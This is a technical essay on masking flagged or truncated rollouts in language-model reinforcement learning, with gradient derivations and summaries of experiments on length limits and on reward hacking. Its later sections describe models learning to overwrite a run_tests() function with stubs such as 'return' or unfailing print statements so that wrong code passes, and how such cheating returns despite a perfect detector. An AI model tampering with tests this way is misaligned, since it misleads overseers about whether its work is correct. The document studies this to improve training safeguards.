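Suppose a model has four possible responses to a coding prompt: an honest correct solution (probability 0.2), an honest wrong solution (0.5), a correct solution that also tries to overwrite the tests (0.1), and a full cheat, which passes only because it overwrites the tests (0.2). The wrong solution earns a reward of 0 and the other three earn 1. The detector flags only the full cheat. These are the proportions used above, with the 30% of correct solutions split in two.

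Each response has its own adjustable number, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the two formulas needed. The gradient of the average reward with respect to a response's logit is the response's probability times its advantage. When the logits move, the change in a response's probability is, to first order,

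$$\Delta\pi_a = \pi_a\Big(\Delta\theta_a - \sum_b \pi_b\,\Delta\theta_b\Big)$$

where $\theta_a$ is the logit of response $a$. The sum is the average movement of all the logits, weighted by probability. A response gains probability if its logit rises by more than that average.

If masking happens before the baseline is computed, the baseline is the average reward of the three unflagged responses, 0.375. Their logits move by $0.2 \times 0.625 = 0.125$, $0.5 \times (-0.375) = -0.1875$ and $0.1 \times 0.625 = 0.0625$, and the full cheat's logit doesn't move. The average movement, weighted by probability, is $-0.0625$, because the wrong answer is the most probable response and its logit moves furthest. The cheat's probability therefore rises by $0.2 \times (0 + 0.0625) = 0.0125$ per unit of step size.

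The table gives the change for all four responses under each treatment, with the starting probabilities in the headings.

| Treatment of the full cheat | Honest correct (0.2) | Honest wrong (0.5) | Correct with attempted cheat (0.1) | Full cheat (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward as scored | +0.0360 | −0.0850 | +0.0130 | +0.0360 |
| Mask after the baseline | +0.0372 | −0.0670 | +0.0126 | +0.0172 |
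| Mask before the baseline | +0.0375 | −0.0625 | +0.0125 | +0.0125 |
| Zero reward | +0.0384 | −0.0490 | +0.0122 | −0.0016 |
| Reward of −1 | +0.0408 | −0.0130 | +0.0114 | −0.0392 |

Masking before the baseline cuts the growth in the cheat's probability to about a third, but the probability still grows. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the other responses gain the 0.0625 that the wrong answer loses. The honest solution gains 0.0375, and the attempted cheat and the full cheat gain 0.0125 each. The update contains no term for the full cheat, which gains because the wrong answer became less likely.

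Masking after computing the baseline adds a second effect. The baseline is now 0.5, so the three survivors' advantages, weighted by probability, sum to $-0.1$. The update therefore lowers the survivors' logits on balance, which raises the full cheat's logit by 0.02.

Giving the full cheat zero reward barely reduces its probability, because the wrong answer loses almost as much probability (0.0490) as the honest solution and the attempted cheat together gain (0.0506). Zero reward can even increase cheating for a while. If the wrong answer starts at a probability of 0.7, the honest solution and the attempted cheat at 0.05 each, and the full cheat at 0.2, the first step with zero reward raises the full cheat's probability by 0.0057.

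When masking is applied before the baseline is computed, whether the full cheat becomes more likely depends on how the example is set up. If the model's 50% of failures are spread evenly over fifty wrong answers, each with its own logit, no single wrong answer is likely enough for its logit to move far, and the full cheat's probability falls by 0.0059 instead of rising by 0.0125. It also falls once honest solutions make up most of the output. Without the $\nabla p$ term, the update doesn't directly optimise the violation rate, but the rate can still rise or fall as a side effect of improving the unmasked rollouts.

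*Natural policy gradient*, a variant that measures a step's size by how much the probabilities change, removes that side effect. To first order, the full cheat with this method changes by +0.10 as scored, +0.02 with the mask after the baseline, exactly zero with the mask before the baseline, −0.06 with zero reward and −0.22 with a reward of −1. These numbers include only the $\nabla p$ terms. People who train language models generally use Adam instead, so side effects are likely.

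The least realistic part of the example is that every response has its own logit. In a neural network, all responses depend on the same weights, and an attempted cheat shares much of its text with a full one. We can represent this by adding one parameter that raises the logits of both, standing for the model's tendency to write its own run_tests(). The unmasked attempted cheat has a positive advantage, so the update raises the shared parameter by 0.0625. When masking comes before the baseline is computed, the full cheat's gain then grows from 0.0125 to 0.0213. In the version with fifty wrong answers, its loss of 0.0059 becomes a gain of 0.0029.

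A mask can therefore remove every full cheat from training and still make full cheats more likely, if similar behaviour stays in and gets a good reward. This may be the more important mechanism in practice, since attempted cheating grew in real training runs where a perfect detector removed the completed cheats.

### Why dropping samples works in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own surviving samples behaves differently. Suppose the trainer samples from the current model, drops the violations and trains the model to reproduce all the survivors, right or wrong, with equal weight. The expected gradient is

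$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi(o) \mid o \notin V\right] = \sum_{o\notin V}\frac{\pi(o)}{p}\,\nabla\log\pi(o) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{o\notin V}\nabla\pi(o) = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla\log p$$

This is the gradient of the log-probability of following the rule, so a small enough step along it lowers the violation rate on that prompt. Davis and Recht prove the result for training on correct answers, and the same proof works for any other pass-or-fail test of a sample. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proves it, as the basis for its training method, MaxRL.

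Violations contribute nothing in supervised fine-tuning either, so the difference must come from the surviving rollouts. These all have a coefficient of +1, so their shared component, $\nabla\log p$, adds up. When a trainer masks before computing the baseline, the survivors' coefficients sum to zero and this component cancels.

MaxRL also shows that training only on successes can have the same average effect as training on them while pushing failures down. With $N$ samples, of which $K$ succeed, the basic estimator gives each success a coefficient of $1/K$ and each failure zero. To reduce noise, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* subtracts the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over all $N$ samples. This gives each failure a coefficient of $-1/N$ but leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the subtracted term has an expected value of zero. Dropping violations from supervised fine-tuning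 therefore already amounts, on average, to pushing them down.

In the four-response example, with independent logits, one step of this fine-tuning lowers the probability of the full cheat by 0.0470, more than a reward of −1 does. But nearly all of that probability goes to the wrong answer, which gains 0.0450, because the trainer kept every rule-abiding sample regardless of quality. If the trainer keeps only samples that are both correct and unflagged, the honest solution gains 0.1280 and the full cheat loses 0.0053. This update equals the zero-reward update divided by 0.3, the probability that a sample passes both tests.

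The logarithm also makes fine-tuning on survivors concentrate on the prompts with the most violations. Since $\nabla\log p = \nabla p/p$, a prompt on which only 10% of rollouts follow the rule gets a weight of 10, and one on which 90% do gets a weight of 1.1. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm to the plain probability, but this weighting looks useful for removing a behaviour.

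With a limited number of samples, the weight is smaller because a prompt with no survivors gives no update. The expected gradient is the full $\nabla\log p$ multiplied by $1-(1-p)^N$, the chance that at least one of $N$ samples survives. This factor is 56% at $p = 0.05$ with sixteen samples, and a prompt on which the model always cheats contributes nothing.

The result holds only if the samples come from the model being trained, because the derivation weights each sample by the model's own probability of producing it. If people or another model wrote the examples, removing the violations doesn't make the gradient $\nabla\log p$. The result also covers $p$ only on the training prompts, and the same change in the model's weights may affect violation rates differently on other prompts.

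### The CGPO theorem

Xu and colleagues state a theorem about the simplest form of their optimiser CRPG, which gives violations zero reward and subtracts no baseline. According to the theorem, the violation rate approaches zero as training continues. After $t$ steps it is at most $O(1/\mathrm{poly}(t))$, meaning that it shrinks at least as fast as one over some polynomial in $t$. The gap between the model's average reward and that of the best rule-abiding policy shrinks in the same way.

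The theorem requires that the best policy never violates a constraint. It also holds only "given a few mild assumptions", which the statement doesn't list. None of the paper's four appendices contains a proof.

Mei and colleagues give one example of such assumptions. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, a separate logit for every response and an exact gradient with no sampling noise. They then prove that softmax policy gradient closes the gap to the best achievable reward at a rate of $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best response has at any point in training.

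With zero reward for violations, a bound on the violation rate follows in one step. Let $r^*$ be the reward of the best rule-abiding response. The model's average reward can be at most $p\,r^*$, so its gap to the best policy is at least $(1-p)\,r^*$. Therefore

$$1-p \;\le\; \frac{\text{gap}}{r^*} \;\le\; \frac{1}{c^2\,r^*\,t}$$

The argument holds only if $r^*$ is positive. CRPG meets this condition whenever a rule-abiding response exists, because its reward is an estimated probability of beating a stored answer, and that estimate is never exactly zero. The condition can fail when the reward is 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise. If the model has no honest way to solve a problem, $r^*$ is 0, and a cheat with zero reward does no worse than any other response the model could write.

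Even where the bound holds, it is far too loose to be useful for a language model. If the best answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. Then $1/c^2$ is more than $10^{38}$, whereas Xu and colleagues trained for 600 steps. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) also notes that this convergence rate has poor constants and relies on exact gradients. The guarantee is also about the long run, so it is compatible with the early rise in cheating under zero reward described above.

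Xu and colleagues ran a slightly different optimiser from the one in the theorem. Theirs multiplies each reward by a factor that falls as the response becomes more likely than it was under the reference model, and reaches zero at a set limit. The limit is meant to prevent reward hacking, but it may also stop the model from concentrating on the best response, as the theorem's optimiser does when it converges.

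*CRPO* (2020), an earlier method with the same lead author, also has a convergence guarantee. Whenever the policy violates a constraint, CRPO switches from raising the reward to reducing the violation. With natural policy gradient, its violations shrink at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, even with infinitely many states. CRPO uses violations as a training signal, so its guarantee doesn't support masking either.

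The simple CRPG update pushes against violations even though a violation's own term is zero, as it would be under a mask. The other terms have positive coefficients, and their expected sum is $\bar r\,\nabla p + p\,\nabla\bar r$, whose first term is that push. The CGPO theorem is therefore not a result about masking. Subtracting a baseline preserves the push as long as violations keep their negative advantages. If a trainer set those advantages to zero, the coefficient on $\nabla p$ would fall from $\bar r$ to $(1-p)\,\bar r$, which shrinks as violations become rare. If the trainer also left violations out of the baseline, the coefficient would be zero.

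No similar guarantee is possible for masking before the baseline. In the four-response example, natural policy gradient with very small steps would raise the surviving responses' average reward to 1 but leave the full cheat's probability at exactly 20%, however long training continued.

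## What happened when over-long answers were masked

Length limits provide the clearest test of whether masking prevents a behaviour. Any response that reaches the limit without an end marker is a violation, so the detector makes no mistakes and the training log gives an exact violation rate. Truncated responses also seldom get reward, because they are usually cut off before the final answer. If truncation becomes more common under a mask, missed violations can't be the cause, so the increase must come from training on the rollouts that weren't masked.

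### Three treatments at an 8,000-token limit

The most direct comparison comes from He and colleagues, who trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. Models of this family average more than 10,000 tokens per answer on AIME 2024, problems from an American school mathematics competition, so a limit of 8,000 tokens cuts many answers short. They sampled 16 rollouts per prompt and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including a truncated response. They used no KL loss, which could have confounded the result.

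One run had no mask, one masked truncated responses after computing the baseline, and one masked them before.

| Treatment of truncated responses | Share truncated | Accuracy over all rollouts | Accuracy of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | Fell | Rose | Fell sharply at first |
| Mask after the baseline | Between the other two | Rose | Fell sharply at first |
| Mask before the baseline | Rose steadily | Fell | Rose |

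Overall accuracy, $p\,\bar r$, fell while finished answers became more accurate, so the share of answers that finished must have shrunk by a larger proportion than their accuracy grew. When the mask was applied before the baseline was computed, the model solved fewer training problems within the limit but did better on the quantity that the update optimised. This looks like a form of reward hacking, according to He and colleagues.

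The order of the three runs matches the gradients derived above, since masking after the baseline weakens the push towards finishing and masking before it removes that push. The gradients don't explain why truncation rose in the last case, though, because removing the push towards finishing doesn't create a push towards truncation. The experiment can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Longer reasoning may have been correct more often among the finished answers, so that reinforcing it pushed more answers over the limit. Or truncated responses may have gained probability when finished wrong answers lost it, as the full cheat did in the four-response example.

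He and colleagues had hoped that masking would protect the quality of long reasoning. They tested all three models on AIME 2024 with a limit of 32,000 tokens, which cuts off few answers, and found the same accuracy for each. The improvement in finished answers under the mask had not carried over. They suggest that the mask left too small an effective batch to learn from. Selection may also have contributed, because if attempts that were going badly hit the token limit more often, the accuracy of the finished answers would rise without the model getting better at mathematics.

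Training without a mask shortened the answers. In the run that produced Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, the average answer, measured with a 32,000-token limit, fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 during the stage that trained with an 8,000-token limit. Accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed roughly the same. When He and colleagues later raised the training limit, answers grew longer again and accuracy improved. Scoring truncated answers as failures therefore reduced truncation without destroying the model's capacity for long reasoning, which had been the main worry.

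A less controlled observation is consistent with the unmasked run. *PAEC* (2026), a study of how to preserve variety in a model's reasoning, tracks how many responses are cut off at the length limit in training where a cut-off response can't reliably earn a positive reward. The share was about a tenth at first, but it soon dropped and stayed low. *PAEC* attributes this to an implicit pressure against long answers.

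### The same comparison with a learned baseline

*EasyPPO* repeats the comparison in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method in which a second network, the *critic*, predicts the expected reward and supplies the baseline. Dropping truncated responses from the updates of both networks corresponds to masking before the baseline is computed, because the critic learns the average reward of finished answers only. If the trainer drops them only from the main model's updates, the critic still learns from every rollout, as it would if masking came after the baseline.

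The first experiment trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 programming problems with graded scores, using 32 rollouts per prompt and a limit of 32,768 tokens. When truncated responses were masked from both networks' updates, the truncated share approached 100%, while the average reward of the answers that finished rose. With no mask, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Masking truncated responses only from the main model's updates gave the most stable of the three runs and the highest overall reward, though truncation spiked and the reward dropped near step 160.

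In a second experiment, on mathematics with an 8,192-token limit, masking in both networks again led to more truncation and lower scores. The run with masking only in the main model performed about as well as the unmasked run for a while and then collapsed.

Two research groups have found that masking before the baseline is computed lets truncation increase, at limits from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens and with two kinds of baseline. The evidence on masking afterwards is weaker. It came first in the single comparison, but that may be partly due to luck, because two of three further runs on the programming task with different critic initialisations collapsed.

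The critic predicts the reward at every token. Suppose a response has reached token 30,000, and most responses that get this far hit the length limit. A critic trained on all rollouts predicts a low reward at that point, so a response that finishes with a good answer gets a large advantage. If the critic is trained only on finished answers, it predicts the reward as if the response will finish, so training gives no credit for finishing, even in the rollouts that aren't masked.

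*EasyPPO* also bounds the difference between the masked and ordinary gradients. For a fixed baseline, and if no single rollout's gradient is too large, the difference is at most proportional to the share of truncated responses. Masking therefore changes the update little if it removes 1% of rollouts, but can change it a great deal if it removes 40%. Truncation did not stay rare in these experiments, so the bound does not guarantee that the change was small.

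### Masking to keep answers long

Luo, Tan and colleagues applied the same mask to truncated responses so that training wouldn't suppress long reasoning in their coding model, described in Agentica's *DeepCoder-14B-Preview*. They started from a 14-billion-parameter relative of the Skywork model and trained it on about 24,000 programming problems, limiting responses to 16,000 tokens until step 180 and 32,000 after that. They then tested it at three token limits on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems.

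| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| DeepCoder | 45.6% | 57.9% | 60.6% |

The last doubling of the limit raises DeepCoder's score by 2.7 points, even though it was never trained at that length, and does not improve the original model's score. At 16,000 tokens, DeepCoder does worse than the original model, which Agentica attributes to its longer answers being cut off. The training failed to stop the model from overrunning a limit, but it did produce a model that uses the extra room, which is what Luo and colleagues wanted.

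Agentica credits the mask for this generalisation but doesn't report a run without it. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia compared training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without masking, using a 32,000-token limit in the final stage. The unmasked model scored higher on all four benchmarks, at limits of both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. At 64,000, it scored 73.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.4% for the masked model, and 48.7% against 45.7% on a recent version of LiveCodeBench.

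The results show a slight sign of the effect that Agentica describes. Doubling the limit added 2.2 points to the masked model's AIME 2024 score and 1.6 to the unmasked model's, with a similar gap on the 2025 problems. But the Nvidia group estimates that a single AIME 2024 score has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so the difference could easily be noise. Both models also started the final stage from a checkpoint whose earlier stages had used the mask. The comparison shows that a model doesn't need masking in the last stage to use 64,000 tokens, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from masking earlier.

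### How the limit changes the result

Liu and colleagues at Nvidia compared training with and without masking at every stage. Masking clearly improved benchmark scores at a limit of 8,000 tokens, helped less at 16,000, made almost no difference at 24,000 and did harm at 32,000. Their explanation is that about 30% of responses exceeded the 8,000-token limit at the start, so scoring them all as failures added a lot of noise, which faded as the limit rose.

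The explanation is plausible but incomplete. He et al. found no benefit from masking even though about 40% of responses were truncated at the same limit, so the truncated share can't be the only factor. The two groups started from different models, and the Nvidia group does not specify whether it masked before or after computing the baseline. This omission makes the results hard to compare, because masking before and masking after had such different effects in the Skywork experiment.

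*DAPO* found a larger benefit. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with no previous training in long reasoning, and added changes to GRPO one at a time. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 30 to 36 with the mask, to 38 with a looser clipping rule, and to 41 with a gradual length penalty. The mask was added first, so the six points measure its effect on plain GRPO, and it might have added less to the finished recipe. For this comparison, *DAPO* reports accuracy but not the share of answers that were truncated, so it supports masking as a way to improve training but provides little evidence about whether masking suppresses over-long answers.

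The length penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and rises steadily to 1 at 20,480, and the trainer subtracts it from the ordinary reward. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5 instead of 1, so a shorter correct answer earns more. Other projects adopted the mask from *DAPO* as a standard ingredient, but most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, apparently ran without it. kalomaze quotes the documentation of verl, the training library that *DAPO* used, in which the developers say this was because the mask overlapped with the length penalty.

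### Useful reasoning or endless repetition

The effect of masking also depends on what the truncated responses contain. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested masking at Alibaba on two versions of Qwen3-8B, a base model and one already trained to follow instructions. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, masking improved accuracy substantially and answers became shorter. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, masking barely helped, and answers were longer than without it.

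Liu and colleagues at Alibaba checked the truncated responses for repetition by searching backwards from the cutoff. More of those cut off at the longer limit had fallen into loops or otherwise failed to stop, while more of those cut off at the shorter limit contained sensible reasoning up to that point. Trainers introduced the mask for sensible answers that were cut short. A looping answer should get a low score, so masking it discards a correct training signal. This may also explain some of the pattern at Nvidia, if most of the answers that overran a 32,000-token limit would never have ended.

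The shorter answers at 8,000 tokens are harder to explain. Liu and colleagues say that the strict limit gives the model an incentive to be concise, but masking can only weaken the pressure from scoring truncation as failure. Another possible explanation comes from their appendix, which reports that weaker models sometimes give the right answer and then keep writing aimlessly until they hit the limit, and the scoring rule still awards them 1. Training reinforces this failure to stop unless those answers are masked, so masking could make answers shorter in such cases.

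They also report that when they trained the instruction-following model without a mask, repetitive responses made up a growing share of truncated ones, and that the mask reversed this trend. They take this as evidence that masking helps the model learn when to stop. However, the measure is a share of truncated responses, not of all responses, so it would also fall if the mask allowed a larger number of sensible long answers to reach the limit, even if the model looped as often as before.

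Masking can also stall training when it removes good long answers. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which many good answers routinely hit the length limit. The mask discarded most of the batch, the remaining rollouts rarely differed in reward, and the model stopped improving. The mask had hidden the underlying problem, which was that the limit was too low, and raising it so that those answers could finish solved it.

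In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate useful long answers from useless ones. Working at Microsoft Research, they trained small Qwen3 models on programming, with a default limit of 8,000 tokens per answer. They first varied the share of truncated answers that they masked. With more masking, answers grew longer faster and settled closer to the limit. Accuracy reached its first peak sooner, but the peak was lower. When they masked every truncated answer, accuracy fell quickly after that peak.

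Their formula computes the baseline over all responses before masking, so some pressure to finish within the limit should have remained. But when few answers hit the limit, that pressure is too weak to counter the reinforcement of longer correct answers, and it becomes strong only once truncation is common. We would therefore expect answers to lengthen until many reach the limit.

Li and colleagues then proposed a *conditional* mask, as part of a method they call MicroCoder-GRPO. It applies to a response only if all of the following hold:

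- The response has reached the maximum length.
- It is correct or incomplete, as opposed to finished and wrong.
- Its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them, which is meant to exclude loops.
- A random draw selects it, with a probability that the trainer sets.

A looping answer keeps its failing score under these rules, so training still discourages it. Because the draw is random, some sensible truncated answers also count as failures. When 30% of the eligible responses were masked, answer length grew about as fast as when every truncated response was masked, and training was more stable than with full masking or no masking.

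The test for loops is crude because, taken literally, it recognises a loop only if the repeated passage's length divides 128. An answer that repeats the same 50-token sentence until it hits the limit would count as sensible reasoning and could escape its low score. The conditional mask also combines a test of content with partial random masking, and Li and colleagues don't show how much of the stability comes from each.

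A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the full method, MicroCoder-GRPO, and a 4,000-token limit scored 23.3% on a recent version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 20.4% for the *DAPO*-style baseline. At 8,000 tokens, the baseline's score didn't change, but MicroCoder-GRPO's rose to 24.0%, which suggests that its model had learned to use longer answers. MicroCoder-GRPO also chooses the sampling temperature differently, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the mask.

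What the mask removes may partly explain why these studies disagree. Masking helps most when the limit is tight and the truncated answers contain good reasoning, because the scores it discards are often wrong. When the limit is generous, few sensible answers are cut off, and masking mainly protects answers that never end from being penalised. Neither case gives a reason to expect less truncation, except where run-on answers were earning rewards.

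### The dispute over overlong filtering

kalomaze's objection, that a mask exerts no pressure against what it removes, is strongest when truncation is the thing the trainer wants to reduce. The Skywork and *EasyPPO* results support it for masks applied before the baseline, under which truncation increased. For masks applied afterwards the objection is too sweeping, since truncation can still fall, as the intermediate Skywork run indicates.

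kalomaze considers one defence of combining the mask with a length penalty. If the penalty works, over-long answers become so rare that the mask has nothing left to remove, and the training distribution matches what users see. But the penalty may be too weak to get there, and many public versions of *DAPO* leave it out altogether. kalomaze would sooner score truncated responses as failures, use the length penalty alone, or fine-tune the model on shorter answers before reinforcement learning begins. Another part of the objection concerns difficulty: harder problems usually need longer reasoning, so a length mask removes more of the training on exactly those problems.

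Practitioners who use the mask mostly defend it as a way to keep training stable. lewtun's (2025) log, *Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*, describes experiments from Open-R1, a Hugging Face project to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning models. Ordinary GRPO was unstable, and answers suddenly grew very long partway through training. Making four updates on each batch sped up learning by about 1.5 times but made training even less stable. Those runs became mostly stable when the team masked unfinished answers, and lewtun concluded that the mask was essential. kalomaze accepts that training can diverge under a fixed length limit when nothing penalises length, especially with plain GRPO, which lacks later corrections for outdated samples.

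The two positions are compatible, and the log contains evidence for both. The mask kept the updates stable, but the model still sometimes produced endless text for no reward. In one example, its solution to a puzzle about dwarves and teacups turned into a long string of hyphenated words. In the runs with four updates per batch, the share of truncated answers rose to about 10% before it declined.

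Training with a mask is also less reliably stable than the log suggests. With the complete mask at Microsoft, accuracy fell quickly, and *EasyPPO* found collapses both with its milder mask and without one. lewtun's comparison covers a short period of training on one model, and according to the log, the best settings need more tests.

The Open-R1 team then saw the training reward keep rising in a masked run while scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, improved at first and then declined. kalomaze suspects that the mask caused the decline, because it removes long attempts at hard problems, but concedes that there are too many confounding variables to prove it.

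One of those variables is the difficulty of the training problems. The decline was smaller when the team removed the easier ones, and training rewards and test scores rose together when it switched to *DAPO*'s mathematics problems. The log records no change to the mask in either case, which suggests that the mask alone didn't cause the decline. The reward for correct formatting is another confound, since the model in one run failed to learn the format and then began to write very long answers.

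The team later blamed small batches, reporting that the collapse disappeared when they raised the number of prompts per batch from 32 to 128. kalomaze looked at the same graphs and thinks one of the 128-prompt runs was also starting to decline. To test kalomaze's suspicion, the team would have needed to repeat the declining run with only the mask removed, and no such run appears in the log.

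## Masking cheating with perfect labels

Masking should help more against cheating than against truncation, because an answer that overwrites the tests earns the maximum reward unless it is masked, while a truncated answer seldom earns any. Wong and colleagues tested this with an error-free label for cheating, which they got by also running the real tests on every rollout. They masked every rollout the label flagged. In a first round of experiments, published in December 2025, cheating stayed below 1%. In a larger second round, in November 2026, cheating took over in four of ten training runs.

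### The loophole and the label

The training set has 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved them in about 20% of attempts. The prompt names run_tests() but doesn't say that the model may define the function itself. The model answers without writing out any reasoning first.

The researchers wanted to rule out the possibility that the model had misread the instructions, so in one run of the first round they also explained in the prompt that run_tests() checks cases with assert statements and raises an error if any case fails. The model still learned to cheat, though only in about 21% of its answers.

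The untrained model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of answers. When trained with the standard prompt and no intervention, it found the loophole within 80 to 100 steps. The trained models cheated in about 79% of test answers. In another 14% they solved the problem but still overwrote the tests, so they tampered with the tests in about 93% of answers. Models trained without the loophole cheated in about 0% of answers.

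The cheats were simple. Some versions of run_tests() contained only "return" or "pass", some printed results without checking them, and some compared a wrong solution with equally wrong expected values.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) uses a nearly identical task with the same rewards. After training without an intervention, Qwen3-4B cheated in 79.0% of test answers, Phi-4-mini in 99.9% and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%, so the cheating isn't specific to Qwen.

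Wong and colleagues sort rollouts into five categories by whether the code passes the real tests, whether it overwrites run_tests(), and whether it passes its own version. The rewards below assume the code compiles.

| Category | Passes the real tests | Overwrites run_tests() | Reward | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | Yes | No | 3.5 | No |
| Honest failure | No | No | 0.5 | No |
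| Correct with overwrite | Yes | Yes, and passes its own version | 3.5 | No |
| Failed overwrite | Usually not | Yes, but fails its own version | 0.5 | No |
| Full cheat | No | Yes, and passes its own version | 3.5 | Yes |

Only the full cheat counts as a violation, so a correct answer that also replaces the tests keeps its full reward and stays in the update.

### Two rounds of results

The first round compared the mask with a penalty of 3.0, using three random seeds and 200 training steps. Each model answered 113 test problems ten times. The masked models cheated in about 30 of 3,390 answers (0.9%), and the penalised models cheated in about 0%. Both sets of models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

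Although the rate of cheating was only 0.9%, it had risen slowly in the masked runs. Attempts to cheat had also increased, even though the mask removed every completed cheat. The researchers had expected a perfect label to eliminate cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an interim version of the work, still reported that the best interventions led to no significant increase in reward hacking.

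The second round used ten seeds and 400 steps, or about six and a half passes through the training problems. The model, rewards and batch size stayed the same. Cheating broke out in four of the ten masked runs, which by the criterion described earlier means that full cheats outnumbered correct answers in those runs.

The mask still helped. On these problems, cheating broke out in four of the ten masked runs, compared with all ten runs without an intervention. If masking had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred experiments. But a developer who needs cheating to stay rare can't rely on a method that fails in four runs out of ten even with perfect labels.

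Wong and colleagues plot one of the failed runs in detail. The label flagged every full cheat, so none entered the policy gradient. But failed overwrites and correct answers with overwritten tests grew to make up most of the unmasked rollouts.

### How the cheat came back

Wong and colleagues' explanation starts with the rollouts that the label leaves in. A correct answer with overwritten tests earns a reward of 3.5, so the update makes all of it more likely, including the lines that define a fake run_tests(). The model uses the same weights for every problem, so it also becomes more likely to write those lines on problems it can't solve, where the result is a full cheat. The mask removes that rollout from the update, but no term in the update lowers its probability. The shared parameter in the four-response example worked the same way.

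The mask also creates a selection effect that the paper doesn't describe. Suppose the model produces 200 rollouts for a problem, and half of them overwrite the tests with a function that checks nothing. Suppose also that overwriting doesn't affect the quality of the code, so 20 of the 100 solutions in each half are correct. In the half that leaves the tests alone, 20 rollouts receive a reward of 3.5 and 80 receive 0.5, an average of 1.1. All 100 overwriting rollouts receive 3.5, and the 80 with incorrect solutions are full cheats. The table shows the effect on the model's tendency to overwrite tests, using advantages before GRPO divides them by the standard deviation.

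| Treatment of the 80 full cheats | Overwriting rollouts left | Their average reward | Average reward of honest rollouts | Total advantage of overwriting rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward as scored | 100 | 3.5 | 1.1 | +120 |
| Mask before the baseline | 20 | 3.5 | 1.1 | +40 |
| Penalty of 3.0 | 100 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

The mask discards exactly the overwriting rollouts whose code was wrong. Those that remain are all correct, so they score above average, and the update reinforces everything in them, including the overwriting. Honest rollouts don't get this advantage because their failures stay in. Under the penalty, the 80 wrong overwriting rollouts also stay in, at 0.5 each, and lower the average for overwriting to 1.1, so overwriting earns no more than honest work.

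The same arithmetic shows that while overwriting is still rare, the mask reduces the push towards it to about a fifth of its unmasked strength, which is the share of attempts that succeed. The mask weakens the push less as overwriting spreads. This would fit the pattern in which overwriting takes over within 100 steps when nothing is done to stop it but increases slowly under a mask.

The calculation changes if the fake tests often fail. Let $s$ be the probability that the code is correct and $q$ the probability that it passes the model's own tests, and assume for simplicity that the two are independent. Among the overwriting rollouts that survive the mask, the share that earn the full reward is

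$$\frac{sq}{sq + 1 - q}$$

This exceeds the honest success rate $s$ only if $q > 1/(2-s)$. With $s = 0.2$, the threshold is about 56%, compared with 20% without a mask. Below the threshold, the update discourages overwriting. With the penalty, an overwriting rollout earns the full reward with probability $sq$, which is never more than $s$.

Models can cross such a threshold by changing how they overwrite the tests. Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B without a mask and found the same sequence in all five seeds for each model. In roughly the first ten steps, many rollouts replaced the tests with assert statements that their own solutions couldn't pass. These rollouts earned little reward, and overwriting declined. After about step 25, overwriting returned with print statements that can't fail, and it soon dominated. The label that Wong and colleagues used doesn't count a failed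 overwrite as a violation, so a mask based on it would not have covered the early attempts.

Failed overwrites earn only 0.5, so their own reward can't explain why they become more common in the masked runs. The increase is better explained as a by-product of the general tendency to write run_tests(). Training discourages failed overwrites only when another rollout for the same prompt has succeeded, so it doesn't discourage them on the hardest problems.

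Shared weights can also spread a penalty from one behaviour to related ones. The first round penalised only full cheats, but the penalised runs still showed few or no increases in cheating. The narrow label was enough for a penalty because penalising a full cheat also lowers the probability of any fake run_tests() it contains.

### Other explanations for the breakouts

Wong and colleagues measured how often each category occurred and confirmed that the mask removed every full cheat. They inferred that the unmasked attempts caused the breakouts. Repeating the runs with a label that covers any attempt to define run_tests() would test this directly, but they report no such experiment. Several other differences and side effects could explain at least part of the result.

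The first is training time. The second round ran for 200 more steps, twice as long as the first, and cheating was already rising when the first round stopped. Longer training probably helped reveal the problem, but it doesn't explain why cheating was rising. The six runs that didn't fail might also have failed with more training. The researchers extended some runs to 800 steps and found almost no change in cheating, but those runs used an easier set of problems.

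Chance alone could explain why no breakouts appeared in the first round. If 40% of masked runs fail, there is a 22% chance that none of three seeds will fail, so the two rounds don't contradict each other. The 40% is itself a rough estimate, because four failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

Which seeds fail may also depend on chance early in training. If overwriting the tests is equally common among correct and incorrect answers, a correct answer that overwrites them would appear only about once in twenty steps at the starting rates. A run with a few of these early on could learn to overwrite the tests well before another run does.

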